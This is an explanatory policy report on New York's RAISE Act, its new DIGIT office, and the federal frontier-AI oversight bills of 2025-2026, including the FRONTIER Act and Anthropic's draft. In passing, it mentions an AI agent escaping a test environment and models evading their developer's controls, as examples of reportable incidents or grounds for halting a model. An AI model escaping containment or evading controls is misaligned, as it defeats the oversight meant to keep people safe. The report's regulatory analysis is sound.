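A large developer may not build, release or run a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

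Like the very similar rules that Illinois adopted a few months later, this is registration and not licensing.

DFS divides the direct and indirect costs of administering the act among the large developers "in pro rata shares", but, as in Illinois, the act gives no formula for calculating those shares.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too, but DIGIT has to review only those from developers. Every three months, large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking to send these summaries less often.

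These filings are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. DIGIT can pass them to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. From January 2028, it produces a yearly report with anonymous information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the act. The act only requires the report to go to the governor, the legislature's leaders and senior members of two committees, though the sponsors have described it as a published report.

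DIGIT's most important power is rulemaking. It can adopt the regulations it needs to carry out the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act gives three examples: information about what happened after an incident, plans for sharing information, and a duty to send safety frameworks to the office.

The last example matters because the act requires a developer to publish its framework, with redactions, but not to send a copy to DIGIT. MultiState describes the office as receiving the safety reports that would have gone to the Attorney General, but the act does not yet require this, at least for frameworks. DIGIT could require copies by regulation, and might also be able to require reports of stolen weights when nobody has been hurt. It probably could not restore the ban on releasing unsafe models, because the examples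 all concern information.

The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), describes DIGIT as the law's enforcer, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million. She can sue if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes certain misleading statements about risk, or breaks its own framework. The law omits the June bill's provision for court orders.

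DIGIT can itself penalise a developer, after notice and a hearing, for breaking the registration rules. The penalty is $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of any company large enough to have to file. A suit by the Attorney General is probably the more serious threat, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations she can pursue.

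### Who wanted the office, and why in a financial regulator

Neither the June bill nor the California text that Hochul offered in its place included a new office, so someone must have added it during the bargaining. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported on the day of the signing that the revised bill, agreed that Friday, would create the office and make developers pay to register. Bores spoke of successful negotiations that week.

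The sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, are the most likely source of the idea for the office. Their release listed the fee-funded office first among the protections that went beyond California's, and they had more reason than Hochul to want additions to her text. But a press release is weak evidence of who had an idea. Hochul's own announcement also mentioned the office, which sits in a department she controls, and she may have offered it in return for agreement on the rest. The office was also not in the June bill, unlike most of what the sponsors are known to have saved, such as the 72-hour deadline.

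MultiState presents the move from the Attorney General to DFS as part of aligning the act with California's law. Alignment can explain why the Attorney General no longer receives the reports, but not why New York created a new office. California sent its reports to an existing office, and New York could have sent its own to its homeland security division, which was already in the bill.

Neither Hochul's statement at the signing nor the sponsors' release gives a reason for choosing DFS. Three explanations are plausible, but all of them are inferences:

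- DFS knows how to supervise companies on a technical subject. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, and thinks it may seek a similar role in AI.
- The superintendent answers to the governor, while New York's voters elect the Attorney General separately. Moving the reports and the rulemaking power to DFS gave Hochul more control over how the state carries out the act.
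- Financial regulators already exchange confidential information with one another. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could use an existing platform for financial regulation to share AI safety reports. His article appeared nine months after the deal, so it describes an advantage of the choice and is not evidence of the motive.

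Hochul said the duties in the June bill were not specific enough. An office that can write detailed rules could address that, but her approval message instead proposed requiring developers to publish frameworks "with standardized criteria."

### Was the office part of a trade?

The outcome looks like a trade. The final law dropped the ban on unsafe releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and required companies to report fewer kinds of incident. Companies also gained time, because the law takes effect in January 2027, a year after California's. By then large developers will have been publishing frameworks under California's nearly identical rules, so most of New York's requirements will be familiar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

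The sponsors got an oversight office that can add to those requirements later without a new statute. They may have valued this more than a higher penalty, because a compromise bill usually gets harder to improve once the governor has signed it. The companies may also have found the office easier to accept because it would oversee mild duties, and so threatened them less than a regulator with the power to enforce the June bill's release ban.

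There is no direct evidence, however, that the companies agreed to the office in exchange for anything. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), technology lobbyists argued that companies needed uniform state laws and won changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. An office with fees and its own rules makes New York's law less like California's, so the lobbyists probably did not welcome it. They may have tried to stop it and lost, or may have put all their effort into fighting the release ban and the penalties.

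Hochul called the law "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" and said it added things that California lacked. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* instead calls the law another unique state standard.

### What the opponents were against

The sponsors said technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions of dollars trying to kill or weaken the bill. Bores also spoke of "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill." Both statements come from the winning side, and neither mentions opposition to the office itself.

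Most of the lobbying campaign cannot have been about the new office, because it targeted the June text or earlier drafts, which gave the work to existing offices. The opposition was strong enough that the governor threatened a veto. Even without a new regulator, the release ban, the $30 million penalties and the prospect of different rules in every state were enough to provoke the industry's opposition. It is unknown how the companies reacted to the office in the few days between its appearance and the signing.

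The other threat came from Washington, where President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Government Technology reported that states that did not comply also risked losing federal money for broadband. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought New York's and California's laws could be prime targets, though California's creates no new regulator. In September 2026, a White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, an objection that applies to states' own AI rules regardless of which office administers them.

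DIGIT could still make the conflict worse, because each new regulation would move New York's rules further from those of other states. It can also reduce the conflict by letting developers follow a suitable federal standard for incident reporting instead, as California's emergency office can, as long as they send DIGIT copies of their reports. The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. California's law has no such limit, and MultiState thinks it could help New York defend against a claim that the state is unlawfully regulating commerce beyond its borders.

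### Preparations for January 2027

Hochul announced DIGIT in her State of the State address in January 2026, before she signed the amendment that created it. DFS then prepared for the law with the state's technology office and homeland security division. The division stayed involved even though it had lost its role in the statute. DFS staff with cybersecurity and AI experience did the early work, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

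On September 21, 2026, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act, making him the office's first full-time employee. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. His background suits a regulator that checks filings, but DIGIT will need other people to judge whether developers' tests, such as those for dangerous biological knowledge, are any good. The administration promised more hires in the following weeks and months but had not said how large the office would be.

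The state budget contains $10.4 million for carrying out the act, including IT systems and staff, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. If DFS recovered all of it equally from five large developers, each would pay about $2.1 million. The number of registered companies is not yet known, and some of the money is for setting up systems, so later charges could be quite different.

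DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register. DFS has also issued guidance setting quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal risks, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT may go beyond guidance and adopt binding regulations, but it is not clear whether the office has begun drafting any.

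DIGIT may get technical help from outside. Along with the portal, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, about five times the act's budget. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The reviewers may have to work from the redacted versions that companies publish, unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring fuller copies.

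Attorney General Letitia James has also been preparing. In September her office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development, which partly replaces the whistleblower provisions that legislators had cut from the bill. On November 17 she announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York will therefore have this unit in addition to the specialised team created by the statute.

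A federal lawsuit could still interrupt these plans. Newsday's September report on the office described Trump's task force but mentioned no suit against the RAISE Act, and in November the state was still preparing for the law to start on time. Hochul said in September that the state could look into further safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably need a new law, because DIGIT can only add requirements about reporting and publication.

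## Who would oversee frontier AI under the federal bills of 2025 and 2026?

Most of the proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge, and only a few would create a separate agency. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would add an official to the department to write rules and license private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop training or using a model. As of December 1, 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

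### An evaluation programme in the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a more modest plan than the licences and independent oversight body they had proposed two years earlier. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which Romney's group had listed in 2024 as one possible regulator. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department information on request. A company that released such a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

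The bill would create a new programme in the Department of Energy. The department could keep a model off the market if its developer refused to cooperate, but a developer that cooperated would not have to pass the tests. The bill leaves the design of a permanent system of federal oversight for later and tells the Energy Secretary to recommend one to Congress. It does not override state laws.

### The White House position

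The Trump administration opposes a new regulator. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress dated March 20, advises against creating "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI." Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, and industry would lead on standards, much as IBM had proposed at the 2023 hearing. On frontier models, the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies understand what the models can do and plan for any dangers.

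Read literally, the advice excludes a new rulemaking body. It still allows a new body that only tests models, or new powers for an existing department.

The White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and control their own use of AI. If Congress followed all of this advice, California, Illinois and New York would lose their frontier laws, and no federal office would take over receiving incident reports.

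The administration has also opposed a state bill directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The bill was a disclosure law that relied on an existing office, so the White House was evidently not just objecting to new agencies.

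The administration cannot repeal state laws by itself. It has relied on an executive order of December 2025, which set up the Justice Department's task force, and on the Federal Trade Commission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the commission voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules can implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Congress has that authority, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

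### Oversight without a statute

The federal government already has an office that evaluates frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026). Congress has not passed a law defining its duties, so the department can change its name, work and leadership. In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to have a former Anthropic researcher run it and chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had left by about late July, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

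A president can also assign work to agencies by executive action. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes a June 2026 action that gave the National Security Agency, the Treasury, the standards institute NIST and others until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring AI systems' cyber abilities and deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models." Developers could choose whether to help repair software flaws.

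Voluntary pledges are weaker still, because companies can withdraw from them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists executive orders and voluntary pledges as the administration's main tools for AI policy.

But CNA also reports that in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A regulator created by statute differs from these arrangements mainly in that Congress decides what it must do and when it may act, and a president cannot abolish it alone. So a statute can also protect developers from arbitrary orders.

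### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed to build on CAISI. Their June 2 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have given a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce most of the duties that the FRONTIER Act later gave to a new official.

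CAISI already existed as an office but would have been new in law. According to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the sponsors wanted to raise its funding from $15 million to $100 million a year. The FAQ calls this an order-of-magnitude increase, though it is closer to sevenfold. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, which might have helped it compete with AI companies for staff.

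The draft's rules for frontier models covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that developers would have had to prepare risk plans before releasing covered models. Neither account mentions a power to halt a model.

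The most contested part of the draft was a three-year ban on state laws about model development. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the ban, warning that technology companies would use it to attack state laws in court. Neither the safety group's objection nor the lawmakers' was about giving the work to CAISI.

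Another House text would have kept such a centre within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The version dated June 22, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would have required the department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days.

### The FRONTIER Act's new official

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill would replace CAISI with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would require more of developers that make and spend more money. The dollar amounts in the table are totals over the previous three years.

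| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register |
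| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess risks continuously |

The FRONTIER Act's test uses spending as well as revenue, which partly addresses the trade associations' complaint about the revenue test in California's SB 53. A startup that has earned $60 million over three years and spent $1 billion on AI would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

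The Under Secretary would have to set binding minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, whereas California lets each company decide how demanding its framework is. The official could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, a limit that Anthropic had proposed for California's compute threshold in 2024.

The Under Secretary would receive reports of more kinds of incidents than the state offices do. Unlike the laws in California and New York, the FRONTIER Act would cover any unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. An AI agent that escaped a test environment would probably count as a reportable incident.

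### Verifiers and corrections

Private firms, rather than government inspectors, would check very large developers. To get a licence to do this, a firm would submit a plan for its assessments, and the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the firm independent of the AI industry. Developers would not need a permit to release a model.

The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is difficult because a model might, for example, speed up drug research by an amount nobody can predict and raise the chance of an engineered pandemic by a small amount nobody can measure. The bill does not say how to weigh benefits against risks, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

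The process for fixing problems has several steps:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary, with any corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

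None of these steps requires the developer to accept a recommendation. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment to check whether the developer made the changes, and must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." That phrase appears among the provisions on verifiers, so the rules may apply only to them. A developer that ignored a recommendation might face an emergency order. It would also risk bad publicity, because it has to publish a redacted version of the report.

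Verifiers could lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which would give them a strong reason to be careful. But the bill would shield a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Careless verifiers would therefore face little other risk if an official was slow to revoke their licences.

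### An office with one line of text

The bill creates the Under Secretary in a single definition, which says only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill authorizes no money for the office and no special pay for experts, and it allows only limited fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have to write several sets of rules in 180 days while hiring staff.

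CAISI's loss of staff may explain why the sponsors preferred to create a new office, though a new office would have the same trouble recruiting. Congress could fund it through another bill or an amendment. Without money, the office would still have more legal power than any state regulator, but perhaps too few staff for even routine work.

The official *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow." The word may have been meant to reassure Republicans, since four months earlier the White House had advised against any new rulemaking body. The office would be new and would make rules, though the sponsors could argue that it would sit inside Commerce, an existing department.

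### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement. Like SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

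The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. To continue it, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Every order would have to describe any corrections that would remove the risk, which is the bill's clearest power to get a developer to change something.

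If a developer receives a provisional order and requests a hearing on the tenth day, the last day allowed, the Secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The decision could therefore come on day 40, which would leave five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The Secretary could not simply issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Developers would have few ways to resist a provisional order. The department would hold the hearing itself, although the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

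The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If such a risk had been the reason for Anthropic's suspension in June, the federal government would have had to use this procedure and explain its decision to Congress within three days.

### Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's framework

Anthropic, which opposed a new state agency in 2024, wants to give strong federal powers to an existing department. In October 2026 it was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's summary of a Politico report. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would register independent evaluators and could ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack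 or a model evading its developer's controls. As in the FRONTIER Act, other federal agencies could not suspend models.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model, with possible court review later, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to convince a judge first. Waiting for a judge could delay the response if a model was already helping someone attack a power grid, although judges can act quickly in an emergency. But the requirement would also keep an administration hostile to a company from shutting down its product for weeks on a preliminary judgment. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Pentagon banned it in February and the government suspended its models in June. That experience may explain why it prefers a judge, but this is an inference.

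Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal also does less than Amodei asked for in June, when he wanted the government to block models that failed safety tests, because a model can fail a test without posing an imminent risk of mass death. Still, the draft shows that Congress could let the government halt frontier models without creating a new agency.

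Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the technical work to NIST. Her framework of October 7, 2026, would have NIST write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and auditors would verify that developers met the standards before releasing covered models.

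These audits could block a model before any sign of an emergency, as could the auditors' certificates in the June 2024 version of SB 1047. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act would do this. But NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, and MeriTalk's account does not identify who would punish a company that released a model without passing the audit.

| Proposal | Who would act | New body? | Could it stop a model? | State regulators |
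|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | New programme | Only if the developer does not cooperate with testing | Unaffected |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Existing regulators | No | No such power proposed | Barred from regulating AI development |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Existing office, given a basis in law | No such power among its main provisions | Three-year ban on state laws about model development |
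| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce Department | New Under Secretary | Yes, by order of the Secretary | Lose most frontier duties, but attorneys general can help enforce |
| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | NIST and auditors | No | Yes, if the developer fails an audit | Not specified |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Commerce Department | No | Yes, if a judge agrees | Some state laws overridden |

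### What state offices would lose

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. This ban has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

The sponsors' summary gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they were targeting, though a court could read the word "new" as sparing duties that states had already imposed. On the sponsors' reading, California's Office of Emergency Services would stop receiving developers' incident reports. New York's DIGIT, the country's only dedicated state regulator for frontier AI, would lose those reports too. It would probably also lose its registration scheme, since the bill forbids requiring registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model, and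 would then have almost nothing left to do.

The bill would leave a new state office without a role but preserve one for state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Their case would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. California's register of AI auditors would probably survive too, because it imposes duties on auditors and the ban only protects developers.

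In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, welcomed the revised bill's safety provisions but objected to overriding state protections. It also noted that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Anthropic's own draft would override some state laws, including California's, so its position depends on whether the draft is strong enough.

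### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass one and 11 to override a veto by President Trump.

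The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, where it remains (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, but Trahan has been preparing a new version. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build better AI systems with little human involvement.

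The main dispute is over state laws. On November 19, Trahan published a summary that adopts "floor preemption," which would let state laws stricter than the federal one survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text. Under floor preemption, DIGIT could continue and write stricter rules, but it is unclear who would decide whether a law is stricter, or whether they would compare the laws clause by clause. For example, New York's law requires developers to disclose ownership details but is weaker on stolen weights than the FRONTIER Act.

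Technology companies want one national standard, which stricter state laws would prevent. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

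Some Democrats want a new agency. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Opponents who delayed the agency would therefore also prolong the pause. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan, proposes an independent AI safety agency and a ban on AI that designs more capable AI.

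Other Democrats would give the work to existing bodies:

- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Mark Warner would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models.
- Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in November, proposes federal safety requirements, independent verification and fines. He would revive the U.S. Digital Service to advise agencies, but Crowell & Moring's summary of his plan does not mention a new regulator for frontier developers.

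Members of Congress also disagree about which committee should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint House-Senate committee. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer has not taken a position on the idea. A congressional committee could investigate AI companies and draft a bill, but it could not license developers or order them to halt a model.

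## Why did new agencies draw opposition that duties given to existing offices did not?

Opponents objected mainly to the powers an overseer would have, and proposals for new agencies usually included the powers they disliked most. Industry also fought proposals to give strict duties to existing offices. Creating a new agency probably drew some opposition in itself, but it is hard to tell from these cases how much.

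The table lists the main proposals. A bill has two rows if lawmakers changed who would oversee it.

| Proposal | New body? | What public officials could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Independent oversight body | License developers | Remained a framework |
| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | Office in the Commerce Department | Oversee protection of frontier models from misuse | Expired |
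| SB 1047 (California), July 2024 text | Frontier Model Division and Board | Issue guidance, reset the compute threshold, seek penalties before harm | Lost the Division in August |
| SB 1047, final text | Board only | Make binding rules for auditors, seek court orders before harm | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California), 2025 | No | Receive incident reports, seek penalties from companies that break their own frameworks | Law |
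| RAISE Act (New York), June 2025 text | No | Enforce a ban on unsafe releases, with penalties up to $30 million | Rewritten at the governor's demand |
| RAISE Act, final text | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Register developers, receive reports, make rules about reporting | Law |
| Utah bill, 2026 | No | Receive incident reports | Died in the Senate |
| SB 813 (California), June 2026 text | Seven-member commission | Publish standards for AI auditors | Lost the commission in August |
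| SB 813, final text | No | Set criteria for private verifiers and designate them | Law |
| SB 315 (Illinois), 2026 | No | Register developers, charge them fees, receive incident and audit reports | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress), July 2026 | Under Secretary of Commerce | Set minimum safety requirements, license verifiers, halt a model | In committee |

### What the cases can isolate

Of the seven proposals in the table with a new body, one became a lasting law, compared with three of the five without one. But most of the proposals with new bodies also included licensing, binding safety requirements or enforcement before harm occurred. If a company fights a bill that would create an agency and also let the state punish the company before anyone is hurt, we can't tell from the outcome which provision the company objected to.

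A bill's strictness explains the outcomes better than whether it created a new agency. A bill counts as strict here if it bans unsafe releases or lets officials license developers, set safety requirements or halt a model, and as mild if it mainly requires companies to publish or report information, or to register. No strict proposal has survived as law, whether a new agency or an existing office was to oversee it. The June 2025 RAISE Act assigned its duties to two existing offices, and Governor Hochul still threatened to veto it.

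Among the mild proposals, SB 53, SB 315 and the final version of SB 813 gave the work to existing offices, while Utah's bill died. New York created a new office, and California dropped the commission proposed in SB 813. One success and one failure are too few to measure how much proposing a new body hurts a bill's chances.

Comparing versions of a single bill is more informative than comparing different bills because more stays the same. The Senate's appropriations committee held the version of SB 813 that relied on the Attorney General, but the Senate passed McNerney's rewrite, which gave much the same powers to a new commission. If the new body had been the main obstacle, the rewrite should have done worse. However, McNerney had by then spent half a year trying to win support, and the committee's reasons for holding the first version are unknown.

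The trade associations kept opposing SB 1047 even after Wiener cut the Division and gave much of its work to an existing agency. In SB 53, the Attorney General remained the enforcer but lost the power to adjust a key definition, a change meant to answer opponents.

### Fear of open-ended powers

Discretion is officials' freedom to decide what a law requires. SB 1047 gave officials a lot of discretion by requiring "reasonable assurance" of safety. A company that fears discretion should object to it in any office, including one it has dealt with for years.

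The SB 53 amendment fits this explanation well, since the Attorney General's office already existed. Anthropic also remained worried about SB 1047 after the Frontier Model Division was removed from the bill, because the Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in a 1987 article that elected politicians use procedure to control agencies' discretion, according to Wikisum's *Administrative procedures as instruments of political control*, part of an archived set of graduate students' notes. Politicians cannot watch every decision an agency makes, and its staff know more about the subject than they do. So they write into law whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must consider and how long it must wait. A public comment period gives companies time to complain to friendly legislators before a rule takes effect.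 Each extra step also slows change, which helps those who want things to stay as they are.

If this theory is right, opponents who cannot remove a power will try to limit it with procedural requirements, and two did something like this. Anthropic was willing to let an existing agency adjust SB 1047's compute threshold, but only upwards and after public comment. CalChamber complained in 2026 that SB 813 did not make clear whether the commission would have to follow the usual comment procedures.

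The same power can look riskier when a new agency holds it. Companies know roughly what kinds of cases an attorney general brings, and their lawyers know how the office negotiates. A new agency has no record, and its conduct depends heavily on the first people to run it. Anthropic complained that the Division had a vague mandate and no experience. If companies oppose new agencies mainly because they can't predict how those agencies will use their discretion, a new agency with narrow powers should alarm them much less.

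New York fits this explanation fairly well, since DIGIT's power to make rules probably covers only reporting and publication. SB 813 fits less well, because CalChamber opposed its commission even after the bill no longer gave it the power to make rules. Part of the complaint was still about discretion, but CalChamber also doubted that seven commissioners could know enough, which was an objection to the commission itself.

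### Fear that a new body would last and grow

An agency with its own staff and budget employs people whose jobs depend on its survival. Companies might therefore accept a duty but oppose an agency that will later seek to impose more. According to Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a 1989 essay by the political scientist Terry Moe described agency careerists as political actors with their own interests.

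Moe argued more broadly that supporters and opponents both shape a new agency. The group that wins the agency knows it may lose power at the next election, so it tries to protect the agency with detailed rules. Its opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions that make the agency less effective. Moe expected that even after the law passes, opponents would "constantly be on the lookout" for ways to weaken the agency or bring it under outside control.

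Some of the proposed AI agencies look designed to be weak. Members of SB 1047's Board had no job security, and the FRONTIER Act authorises no money for its Under Secretary. But there is no evidence that opponents asked for either feature.

The prediction of continued attacks has already come true in New York. Less than four months after Hochul signed the amendment that created DIGIT, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a federal bill that would take away nearly all its work. But the bill would also stop California's emergency office from receiving developers' incident reports, so its sponsors were targeting state duties in general.

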